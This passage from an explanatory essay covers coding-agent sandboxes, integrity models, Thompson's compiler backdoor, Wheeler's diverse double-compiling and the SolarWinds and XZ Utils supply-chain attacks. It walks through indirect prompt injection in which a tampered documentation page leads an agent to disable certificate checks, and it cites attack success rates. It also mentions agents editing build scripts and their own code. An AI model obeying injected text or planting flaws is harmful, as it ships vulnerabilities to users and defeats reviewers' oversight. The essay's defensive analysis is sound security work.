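# Sandboxes and the integrity of code written by AI agents

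## What a sandbox protects, and how a flaw can leave it

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete a task. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are widely used examples. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes agents in 2026 that install packages, run tests and upload code on their own, and many developers who approve every step in advance. The host is the machine and user account an agent runs under. The workspace is the project folder it may change. If nothing confines the agent, it can read, delete or send anything the developer can.

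A sandbox takes away most of that power. It is a set of rules, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limit which files and network addresses the agent's processes can reach. These rules apply only on the host. After somebody accepts the agent's code into the project and a company ships it, the code runs on computers that the sandbox never covered. If an outsider's text has led the agent to write a security flaw, that flaw can ship even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

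### How the confinement works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop at the centre of AI agents. On each turn, ordinary software sends the model the whole conversation so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The software carries out any request and adds the result to the conversation for the next turn. Since the model only produces text, a sandbox has to confine the processes that the software starts in response.

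Claude Code, for example, runs a command such as a project's tests inside a boundary that the operating system enforces, according to Anthropic's documentation. Any process that the command starts has the same limits. When one of these processes tries to write a file, the operating system checks the path. By default, it allows writes only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any folders the user has added. A few places inside the workspace are still closed to writing, including Claude Code's own settings, because a command that changed them could widen its own access. But by default a command can read almost the entire computer, including files with passwords and keys, unless the user blocks those paths.

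On Linux, the sandbox runs the command in a separate network namespace, a private environment with no connection to the outside. Traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the requested server's name against a list of allowed domains, which is initially empty. Codex has similar restrictions. According to OpenAI, its default mode for local work permits edits and routine commands within the workspace, but those commands have no network access until the user enables it.

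The boundary has gaps that users can easily overlook. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The built-in tools that edit files and fetch web pages run outside it under separate permission rules, so the domain list for commands does not limit the fetch tool. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a stricter setup for the company's own staff. It restricts outbound traffic to expected destinations and serves web pages only from OpenAI's cache, though the cached pages still contain text written by outsiders.

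### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Much of what a coding agent reads is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written. OWASP lists bug reports, comments on proposed changes, README files, the changelogs of other people's packages, error messages and web pages. Prompt injection is untrusted content that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in material that the model reads during its task.

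The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022. Most early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker with no access to the system puts text where the model is likely to retrieve it. The researchers demonstrated it on Bing Chat, on applications they had built themselves and on GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as a programmer typed. In the Copilot trial, text in an imported package affected the suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on context and weakened considerably inside larger applications. They also foresaw a subtler attack, in which altered documentation biases the tool towards writing vulnerabilities. These demonstrations covered single cases. Later experiments on repair agents, which are coding agents that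 take a bug report and write the fix, measured how often attempts to plant flaws succeeded.

Agent software labels its text by source. Costa and colleagues describe a conversation as a list of messages, each marked as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. But before every call to the model, the software joins the list into a single string, and the labels become part of the text. Training can make a model give less weight to instructions in a tool result than to those from its user, but no mechanism stops the tool result's text from shaping the output.

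Databases once had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a query and the database executes part of that text as a command. Parameterised queries solved this by setting the structure of the query first and adding the visitor's text afterwards, purely as a value. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that this solution relies on the grammar of SQL, which lets a parser tell a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the difficulty to the model itself, which only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. On that view, prompt injection attacks "may never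 be totally mitigated".

Training and filters make a single attack less likely to succeed, but an outsider can usually try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, showing that the attack success rate in coding environments rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63.0% with a hundred.

### Three harms, and the one that stays inside the rules

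An agent that follows instructions in an outsider's text can damage the host, such as by deleting the user's documents or altering the files that run when the user logs in. A sandbox guards against this harm directly, because those files are outside the folders the agent can write to.

It can also steal secrets by reading a key or private source code and sending it away. A sandbox protects against this only if it limits both file and network access. Anthropic warns that without network isolation a compromised agent could send out the user's keys, and that without file isolation it could tamper with the system to regain network access. Even with both, allowing a broad domain, such as the whole of the code-hosting site GitHub, can leave a way to send data out.

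The remaining harm is a flaw in the product. Suppose the agent writes a planted vulnerability, a security flaw that an attacker arranged to have in the code. The agent writes it to a file in the workspace, where the user wants the agent to write. The operating system checks the file's path but not what the contents mean, so the write succeeds. Nvidia excludes manipulated output from the scope of its guidance on sandboxing agents.

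In that case the code lacks output integrity, the property that an agent's code does what its user asked and contains nothing an outsider caused the agent to add. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) defines two related properties for agents of all kinds. Instruction integrity requires that every action be caused by an instruction from an authenticated user, and data-flow integrity requires that data passed to tools respect limits based on its origin. Instruction integrity is hard to apply to code. The user asked for the file, so the act of writing it has a legitimate cause, but one argument on one line has a different cause, and a check on whole actions will miss this. Data-flow integrity comes closer to covering the case, if somebody can tell which words of a web page influenced which line.

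Costa and colleagues note that models make mistakes even when all their data is trustworthy, so an agent can write an insecure line of code without an attacker. An accidental flaw may be identical to a planted one, so inspecting the code can reveal a flaw without showing how it got there.

A sandbox gives some protection against the third harm, because a short domain list reduces the number of strangers whose pages a confined command can download. But a stranger's text can also reach the agent without network access, through a bug report pasted into the task or a README already in the workspace. Sandboxing also means that people review less of what the agent does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents fewer approval requests as a benefit of the design, which it is for someone worried about the host. In one mode, commands that change files within the permitted folders run without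 a prompt, even where the ordinary editing tool would have required one.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) states the general point as a theorem: a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. A planted flaw passes through several layers on its way out, so the theorem does not rule out detecting it, but it does suggest that detection has to happen somewhere other than the file and network boundary.

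### Lampson on leaks, Biba on contamination

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) separates these problems. It considers a customer who runs a service program written by somebody else. Even if the customer blocks all unauthorised access, the service can still harm the customer in two ways. It "may not perform as advertised", or it may leak the customer's data to the service's owner. The note focuses on leaks, listing six routes, from files left where the owner can collect them to the amount billed to the customer, and proposing rules for closing them. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad output short of program certification, meaning some assurance that the program itself is right, and set the matter aside.

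Lampson noted that incorrect outputs at least leave the customer with evidence. This helps little with planted vulnerabilities, because the code performs its visible task correctly and the evidence goes unnoticed until somebody examines the right line or exploits it. For legitimate outlets such as the bill, Lampson's remedy is to have the customer determine what goes into them. That does not work for an agent's patch, because a user who could determine every line in advance would not need the agent.

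When Kenneth Biba wrote MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) for the United States Air Force, military security models protected secrets from disclosure. Biba wanted to protect information from sabotage. He distinguished direct sabotage, such as writing into a protected file, from indirect sabotage, which works through data or procedures that a malicious party has prepared for others to use. The report compares direct sabotage to an assault with a knife and indirect sabotage to poison in food.

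Biba's model gives an integrity level, il, to every subject (an active process) and every object (a file or other store of information). The strict version of the policy has two main rules:

- Subject s may read object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o). A subject may not read down.
- Subject s may modify object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s). A subject may not write up.

A third rule stops a subject from invoking another of higher integrity. Suppose a process s reads object A and then writes object B. The rules require il(B) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(A), so B cannot rank above A. The same inequality holds at every further step, so nothing from a low-integrity source can reach a high-integrity destination, however many processes and files it passes through.

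Biba's low-water-mark policy provides the same guarantee in a different way. It permits any read, but afterwards the reader's integrity level becomes min(il(s), il(o)), the lower of its own level and that of the thing it read. Work based on low-integrity input is therefore also low-integrity. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses a modern version with only two labels, trusted and untrusted, where anything derived from both counts as untrusted.

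An agent might start with its user's level of trust, work on a trusted project and try to open a public web page. The strict policy forbids this. The low-water-mark policy lets the agent read the page, but the agent may no longer write to the project afterwards. Narisetty and colleagues apply Biba's model to agents in this way. David C doesn't name Biba but similarly recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

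Either policy would block the planted flaw, but would also remove much of the agent's usefulness. MITRE's report acknowledged that under the low-water-mark policy, a program can lock itself out of files it needs and recover only by starting afresh. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where treating the whole screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. Tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent avoid this problem, because one fixed sequence of tool calls solves them whatever the data contains. Repairing a bug from a stranger's report is not data-independent, because the contents of the report determine the repair.

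Today's sandboxes most resemble the ring policy, which Biba ranked as weaker. It fixes each subject's level, forbids writing up and allows reading at any level. According to MITRE's report, because nothing outside the program controls what it reads, the program must validate its own input, and somebody must verify that it does. In a coding agent, this validation is left to a language model, which has no dependable way to separate instructions from data.

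### One line of code on its way to the users

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that fetches a URL and returns the contents. When a program opens a secure connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties the server's name to its cryptographic key. The program should check the signature, the name and the dates. Most networking libraries let a programmer turn this check off with a single setting, which has legitimate uses in testing. The connection is still encrypted without the check, but the program may be connected to an impostor.

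The agent looks up the library's documentation and opens a page where an outsider has added text. The domain list or the permission rule for the fetch tool controls this step. The user has approved the site, and that approval covers whatever the site contains at the time, so the read is allowed.

The page then enters the model's context as a tool result. At this point, only the model's training, and perhaps a filter on incoming text, can keep the outsider's text from influencing the output. File and network rules don't control how text in a prompt affects what the model writes. In this example, the outsider's text does influence the model, which writes the function with certificate checking turned off.

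The agent saves the function in the workspace, and the operating system allows the write because the path is inside the permitted folder. If the agent tests the function, the network limits may even hide the problem, since the function can connect only to approved servers through the proxy.

Next the agent assembles its edits into a patch, a proposed set of changes to a code base, and submits it as a pull request so that it can be reviewed before anyone merges it into the project. Submitting requires a credential and a connection to the code host, and the developer has granted both for this purpose. Nothing leaks in Lampson's sense, because the patch contains no secrets and goes where it should.

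The change then goes to continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. A typical test fetches a known page and compares the contents. It passes, because a function that accepts every certificate also accepts valid ones. A test that presents a bad certificate and expects a refusal would fail, but somebody has to think of writing it. OWASP advises adding such negative tests that the agent did not write, because tests from the same agent as the code provide no independent assurance. A scanner that searches source code for known bad patterns could also flag this line, since disabled certificate checks are a familiar pattern. A missing permission check specific to one project would be much harder to find that way.

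A human reviewer then reads the patch. This is the first control in the sequence that depends on a person judging what the code means, and the sandbox has no part in it. The reviewer sees a function that fetches a URL, as described, with the certificate setting among several others. OWASP warns that reviewers anchor on the requested change and miss edits elsewhere in the patch. The certificate setting is inside the requested change, but a hurried reviewer may take it for a deliberate choice.

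After approval, the build system compiles the merged source and the project signs the release. The signature lets users confirm that the file came from the project unaltered. The flawed release passes this check because the flaw was in the source before the build began.

The release reaches users and runs with the permissions of their accounts, on their networks. Someone who controls a public wireless network can answer in place of the real server with an invalid certificate. The function accepts the certificate and returns whatever that person sends. The agent's sandbox on the developer's machine has recorded no violation.

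## Thompson's compiler backdoor of 1984 and Wheeler's test for it

In the certificate example, the flaw was in the source code, where a reviewer could have seen it. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, described a backdoor that does not appear in the source code in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the published version of his Turing Award lecture. Reviewers read source code that has no flaw, and the project builds exactly that source, but the compiler adds a backdoor to the finished program. David A. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a test that exposes such a compiler. A coding agent also turns one text into another, so the same test might seem to apply to it.

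### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into an executable, the file of instructions a computer runs. Hardly anybody reads executables, so a security team normally inspects a program's source and assumes that the executable does the same thing. Wheeler makes this assumption precise by saying that an executable corresponds to its source if it always behaves as the source specifies, provided the machine it runs on works correctly. An executable that does not correspond to its source is corrupted, whether or not anyone intended it.

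Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates. The C compiler that Thompson worked with, for example, was written in C. Another compiler must turn that source code into an executable before it can run, and the convenient choice is the previous version of the same compiler. Version 5 compiles the source of version 6, and version 6 compiles the source of version 7. Developers may also compile a new version again with itself, since a compiler that produces faster programs can make itself faster that way. The first compiler in the line has to be built differently, for instance by writing it in another language. Anyone who uses the newest version depends on all the executables before it.

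### The lecture's argument

Thompson starts from an old programmers' exercise of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. The usual trick is to store most of the program's text inside the program as data and print it twice, once as data and once as code. Such a program matters for the attack because it can be generated automatically by another program and can carry any amount of additional material, which it copies along with the rest.

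Next, Thompson shows that a compiler's executable can contain information that its source lacks. In C, programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line. The part of the compiler that handles this defines \n as \n. This circular definition works because the executable that compiles it already contains the right number for that character. Suppose the compiler's developers want to add \v for a vertical tab. They cannot define \v as \v yet, because the existing compiler rejects it. Instead they write the character's number, 11, compile the source, and install the result as the official compiler. They can then replace the 11 with \v, and the source compiles. Every later executable still contains the number 11, copied from the executable that compiled it, although the source no longer does.

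Thompson then replaces the number 11 with a backdoor. He adds code to the compiler that recognises the source of the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this, so he adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and, with the self-copying method, inserts both additions into the new executable. He compiles this source once, installs the result, and deletes both additions from the source. The source of both programs is now clean. But when somebody compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler, the new compiler contains both additions, and any login program it compiles has the backdoor.

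Recompiling the whole system from inspected source does not remove the backdoor, because the compromised compiler inserts it again. Thompson concludes that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and adds that he could as well have targeted an assembler, a loader or hardware microcode. A common check on compilers, which GCC (the GNU project's compiler) also uses, does not detect the backdoor either. Developers have a new compiler compile its own source repeatedly and confirm that the last two results are identical, but a compiler that copies its backdoor accurately passes this check.

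### The Air Force review and the code of 1975

Thompson credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document". This was *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974), a review of the Multics operating system by two Air Force officers. They had considered trap doors patched directly into an executable, which leave no trace in the source but disappear when somebody recompiles the system. A trap door in the compiler for PL/I, the language of most of the Multics supervisor, would survive recompilation. Since that compiler was itself written in PL/I, the trap door could also reinsert itself whenever the compiler was recompiled. Karger and Schell estimated that this attack would cost perhaps five times as much as the ones they had carried out, and thought that a foreign agent would find even several hundred times as much trivial.

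Karger and Schell only proposed the compiler trap door, but they did plant a simpler one. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recall that they placed a harmless trap door in the Multics development system at MIT, and that the manufacturer, Honeywell, then delivered it to the Air Force's computer in the Pentagon. Their earlier report had hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after the report was published, when a security audit at General Motors turned up an odd error code. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to supply source code so that the Air Force could recompile the system, a precaution that a compiler trap door defeats.

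Thompson kept the code of his attack, and in 2023 Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, asked him for it. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, about nine years before the lecture appeared in print. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. Cox ran it on a simulator of the Unix of that time. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the compromised one was 12,918, about 20% larger, so anyone with a clean copy could have seen the difference.

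Thompson had also tried the backdoor on another group at Bell Labs by arranging for them to copy the compromised compiler. Because of a bug, the compiler grew by a byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually broke the backdoor's copying mechanism, but by Thompson's account they never found out what it was. Defenders cannot count on an attacker making such a mistake.

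Cox also got a variant working in the present-day Go compiler, but he doubts that attackers need anything so elaborate, because hardly anyone checks that the executables they download match the published source. A cruder attack on build tools did reach the public in 2015, when attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's development software. The counterfeit added malicious code to the apps they built. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* cites an estimate of more than 4,000 affected apps.

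### Compiling twice, with a compiler from elsewhere

Switching to a different compiler is not much of a defence, because it replaces one unverified executable with another. Comparing the output of two compilers doesn't work either, because two correct compilers translate the same source into different instructions, and no general method can decide whether two executables behave alike. Henry Spencer briefly described a way to solve this problem in a 1998 posting. Wheeler developed it in a 2005 conference paper and then in his dissertation, and called it diverse double-compiling.

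Write c(S, X) for the executable that results when compiler X compiles source S. Let A be the executable of the compiler under test, S the source that its makers say it came from, and T a compiler from an independent maker. In the simplest case the makers had the compiler compile its own source to produce A. The test then goes as follows:

1. Compile S with the independent compiler: B₁ = c(S, T).
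2. Compile S again with the result: B₂ = c(S, B₁).
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

B₁ will differ greatly from A, because T generated its instructions. But B₁ and A should both be the program that S describes, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will produce different executables from it, but both will print 4. In the test, the input is S and the output is a compiler, so B₂ should be identical to A, bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, the comparison will fail, because A had no part in making B₂ and so B₂ will lack the backdoor.

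The 2005 paper covered only compilers that had compiled themselves. The dissertation extends the test to a compiler whose parent, the compiler that produced it, has its own source code. If the parent's source is Sₚ, the steps become B₁ = c(Sₚ, T) and B₂ = c(S, B₁), and the comparison with A stays the same.

A match proves that A corresponds to S under a few assumptions. T must translate Sₚ correctly, including any non-standard features Sₚ uses, and Sₚ must describe a compiler that translates S correctly. The compilers, machines and comparison program used for the test must contain nothing that would alter this particular result. Wheeler expressed the argument in formal logic and used an automated theorem prover to produce the proof.

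To expect a match, the parent compiler must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and the makers must have built A the way they say they did. T does not have to be deterministic. It may be slow, lack most features, or even contain malicious code, as long as none of that affects the test.

A compromised A would pass only if something in the test put the same backdoor, bit for bit, into B₂. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both A and T without knowing which compiler the defender will choose as T. The defender can choose T after the attack, write a small compiler in private, or repeat the test with several compilers. Cox points out that the tester doesn't need to know which of the two compilers is suspect, because a match means that either both are clean or both have the same backdoor.

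John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different developers write programs to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This is a good reason to doubt arguments that assume independent errors. Wheeler replies that his test doesn't depend on that assumption, because a self-copying backdoor is intricate code with a purpose, and two compiler makers will not both write it by accident.

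A match does not show that S is safe, because A passes whenever it corresponds to S, even if S contains a visible backdoor. The test makes reading the source worthwhile again, but it matters which versions people read. In what Wheeler calls a pop-up attack, an attacker adds self-copying code to the source of one version and removes it from the next. The code survives in later executables, but a person who compares only the oldest and newest source will not find it, and testing only the oldest executable will also miss it.

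### Results with tcc, Lisp and GCC

Wheeler first tested version 0.9.22 of tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the independent compiler. The files differed because of two faults in tcc, not an attack. tcc mishandled a conversion involving 8-bit numbers, so a copy compiled by tcc chose longer instructions than a copy compiled by GCC, though they had the same effect. It also stored 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, which were left with arbitrary values. With both faults patched, the files were identical.

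Only one of Wheeler's trials tested whether the method would catch a real backdoor. It used a pair of small Lisp compilers by the researcher Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately compromised. Both could reproduce themselves when given the correct source, and both correctly compiled a simple factorial function. With GNU CLISP as the independent compiler, B₂ matched the correct executable and differed from the compromised one. The differences led directly to code that singled out a login program.

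GCC itself was much harder to test. Wheeler tested its C compiler, version 3.0.4, against version 11.0 of Intel's C++ compiler, which also compiles C. GCC stored the name of its build folder in its executable, so both builds needed the same folder name. The files still differed, and Wheeler spent a long time finding out why. Contrary to its documentation, GCC's build procedure reused one library from the first stage without recompiling it, so the result contained code generated by two compilers. After he corrected the procedure, the files were identical.

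That is good evidence that the method works on an industrial compiler, but weaker evidence about the copies of GCC that people were using, because Wheeler built the executable he tested for the experiment. Earlier attempts on the compiler shipped with Fedora, a Linux distribution, had failed because the project had not recorded everything needed to recreate that compiler. In the trial, Wheeler also trusted the assembler, the linker and the operating system without testing them.

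A mismatch proves that at least one assumption is false but doesn't show which one. For tcc and GCC, ordinary bugs and a faulty build procedure caused the mismatches. To establish malice, someone has to examine the bytes that differ, as Wheeler did with the Lisp compiler.

The test has had little use outside Wheeler's own work. Wheeler knows of at least one such use, on the C compiler in GNU Mes, a project that helps to build a whole operating system from source. Its developers compiled it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical files every time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because most of the checks relied on GCC and shared other components.

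### Reproducible builds and bootstrappable builds

Comparing executables bit by bit works only if repeating a build gives the same bits, and ordinary builds often do not, because the executable includes details such as the time, the folder and the user's name. Even in Cox's simulator, two copies of the compromised compiler differed at first because each contained the name of its source file. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets an identical file. Lamb (2025), in *free software activities in october 2025*, says the purpose of reproducible builds is to let several outside parties agree on whether somebody has compromised a build.

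This works well against an intruder on one build machine, because other people's machines will produce a different file. It works less well against Thompson's backdoor, because everyone who rebuilds with the same compromised compiler gets the same compromised result. It also doesn't help when the tampering is in the source package that everyone starts from, as with XZ Utils in 2024.

The practice advanced considerably in 2025 and 2026, especially in the Linux distribution Debian. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, reported in February on a service that had started over the previous year and tries to rebuild Debian's official packages. In May, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now blocks new packages that the service cannot reproduce from entering its testing branch,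 from which the next release will come. It also blocks updates that would make a package already there unreproducible. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that the service was reproducing over 98% of the packages for that release on every type of processor. The service uses files that record the conditions of the original build.

Other distributions are adding similar checks. Reproducible Builds (2026) mentions verification support in openSUSE's build service and a decentralised monitoring system for NixOS. Later steps in distribution can also undo progress. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal. Developers are still repairing packages one by one, and Lamb (2026) submitted more than eleven such fixes in July 2026.

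Bootstrappable builds address the earlier compilers used to produce a compiler, which reproducible builds leave unchecked. They aim to start from an executable small enough for a person to inspect and to build everything else from source in steps, for example from a minimal assembler to a simple C compiler and then to GCC. GNU Mes is one of these steps in the Guix operating system. By 2023, Guix's developers had reduced the starting program to 357 bytes, though they still needed an existing interpreter to run the process. The live-bootstrap project, which appears in the August 2025 report from Reproducible Builds (2025), follows the same approach. Wheeler's page also lists a January 2026 work by Laurent Huberdeau on a reproducible C toolchain that starts from the standard Unix command shell.

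Go's developers instead build each version of the compiler with an earlier released version, in a chain that goes back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was still written in C. Cox argues that a backdoor could not stay hidden in this chain, because the compiler never has to compile itself. But the chain begins with a C compiler, which needs checking by other means.

### The test applied to a coding agent

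When a coding agent plants a vulnerability, the flaw is in the source. The compiler translates it faithfully, so the executable corresponds to its source in Wheeler's sense. Diverse double-compiling would find no fault in the compiler, rebuilders would obtain the same flawed file, and Debian's service would count the package as reproduced. These methods protect the path from source to executable, where nothing went wrong. The defender is better off than Thompson's victims in one respect, because a person who reads the right line of source can see the flaw, while reading the source would not have revealed Thompson's backdoor.

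One could treat the agent as a kind of compiler, with the user's request as its source code and the patch as its executable. The test would then be to give the same request to a second, independent agent and compare the two patches.

Wheeler's test is hard to apply to AI agents, partly because their output is non-deterministic. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so one agent can answer the same request with two different patches. Fixing the random choices would remove some of this variation, but a tester still could not expect two different agents to write identical code. Wheeler does not expect compilers from different makers to produce the same bits either. He compares files produced by two executables of the same program, the parent compiler as its makers built it and as T built it. To copy his design, a tester would need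 a readable description of the first agent's model and independent tools that could turn it into a second model with identical behaviour. No such description exists, because a model gets its behaviour from training.

A patch also has no specification that defines what is correct. The C standard defines what the language's constructs mean, and a compiler either respects that or has a bug. A request for a function that fetches a URL can lead to many acceptable programs that differ in structure, names and error handling, so a difference between two agents' code is not a sign of tampering. Testers could compare what the programs do on sample inputs, but a planted flaw may appear only on inputs that nobody tries. Wheeler made the same objection to a method that compares compilers on randomly generated programs. He thought it was useful for finding ordinary errors but extremely unlikely to find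 a malicious compiler.

Agreement between agents would not be reassuring either. Thompson's attack corrupts one executable, which could not have affected T, whereas a prompt injection corrupts the material that the agent reads. Two agents that open the same altered page may both write the same flaw, particularly if they run on the same model. Wheeler's answer to Knight and Leveson does not apply here, because one piece of text can mislead both agents without any coincidence. Withholding the page from the second agent would restore some independence, but a repair agent needs to see the bug report to know what to repair.

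The pop-up attack applies more easily to agents. Agents can edit build scripts, the instruction files that later agents read, and in some systems their own code, as in a 2026 experiment modelled on Thompson's attack. A change to any of these could bring a flaw back after somebody had removed it from the product, and a reviewer who looked only at the product's current source would not find the cause. For compilers, Wheeler recommends running the test on every release before anyone compiles with it or, where that is impractical, occasionally, at unpredictable times. He notes that thoroughly examining every change to the source can also prevent the attack. The test does not work on an agent's files, so reviewers have to read each change when the agent makes it, including changes that a later commit removes.

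## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: tampering between source code and release

Thompson hid his backdoor in a compiler, but two later attacks on widely used software got a similar result by simpler means. At SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, intruders changed a source file only while the product was compiling. The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor put a changed build script into the release but kept it out of the public repository. Reading either repository would not have revealed a working backdoor, and both releases carried valid signatures.

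### A source file swapped during compilation

Companies and governments use SolarWinds' Orion platform to monitor their networks. *What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, by the security training organisation SANS, reports that SolarWinds has over 300,000 customers, including 425 of the Fortune 500 and much of the US federal government.

In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. Five months into the investigation, the company reported that the intruders had been in its development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019. It could not establish how they first got in, but thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed passwords or a deceptive message to an employee.

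The intruders made a trial run in October 2019. According to *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 106 reports on SolarWinds, XZ Utils and the Log4j vulnerability, the intruders inserted empty classes, which do nothing, to see whether the developers would notice. They began adding the real backdoor, which investigators named SUNBURST, to Orion builds on 20 February 2020.

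*SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, describes the program that the intruders installed on a build server. The program checked every second whether the server had started to compile Orion. When it had, the program replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor before the compiler read it, then restored the original after compilation. It first checked that the file was the version the intruders expected, because a failed build would have made the developers look for the cause.

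SolarWinds found that the intruders had not modified its source code repository. A developer who checked the build server's source folder after a build would have seen the original file there too.

SolarWinds then signed the compiled component as it would any other and posted it on its update site. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature to 24 March 2020. The signature was genuine, and SANS saw no sign that anyone had stolen the certificate. Customers who checked the signature correctly concluded that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had altered it since SolarWinds signed it.

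### From 18,000 downloads to fewer than 100 victims

SolarWinds says that up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran Orion on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not reach its operators. SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of DNS data (records of the server names that computers look up) and says that it agrees with estimates from the US government. FireEye found victims among governments and among consulting, technology, telecom and extractive companies on three continents and in the Middle East.

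The backdoor waited up to two weeks after installation before sending any traffic, which it disguised as Orion's own. In June 2020 the intruders, still unnoticed, removed the backdoor from the build environment. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, blocked an attack through its own Orion server on 5 October and told SolarWinds, but thought the incident was isolated. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that it believes were related. In the first, SolarWinds, the customer and two outside security firms had failed to find the cause of some suspicious activity.

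FireEye discovered the attack while investigating a break-in at its own company. It notified SolarWinds on 12 December 2020, as iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* reports, and published its findings the next day, more than eight months after SolarWinds had signed the component. The US government blamed hackers working for the Russian state, and FireEye's report now attributes the campaign to APT29, a group that researchers link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

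Neither reviewing Orion's source nor checking signatures would have revealed the swap. Catching it required compiling the repository's source on a clean machine and comparing the result with the file on the update site. That comparison requires a reproducible build and access to the source, and customers did not have the source because Orion is proprietary.

SolarWinds has since adopted a version of this check. It builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection. The comparison would not expose a change to the repository itself, because all three environments would compile the same altered code.

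### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free tools and a library, liblzma, for compressing files. Linux distributions use it to unpack software, and the Linux kernel also uses it. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years without pay.

Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows the person or group who took over the project. An account named Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch to the project's mailing list in October 2021, and more useful patches followed. From April 2022, two correspondents, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project on. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that this was "an unpaid hobby project", and that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future. Cox thinks the two correspondents were probably fake identities created to push Collin into sharing control. By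 the end of 2022 Jia Tan could merge changes directly into the repository, and in March 2023 they built their first release.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the repository), along with messages and GitHub activity, to see what Jia Tan had done in that time. Most of the work was documentation and translation, which few people examine closely. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, answered users' questions and announced releases. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. Przymus and Durieux conclude that this pattern would have been hard to distinguish at the time from the work of an enthusiastic volunteer.

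Other projects also trusted Jia Tan. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them random input, to exclude from its tests a feature that the backdoor later relied on. An automatic check labelled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact for XZ with a history of contributions, and OSS-Fuzz soon accepted it.

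### A release archive that differed from the repository

Open-source projects usually publish each version as a release archive, a compressed copy of the source that distributions download and compile. GitHub generates one automatically from the repository. Many C projects also upload their own archive, which includes build files that a developer generated on their machine. These archives therefore differ from the repository for legitimate reasons.

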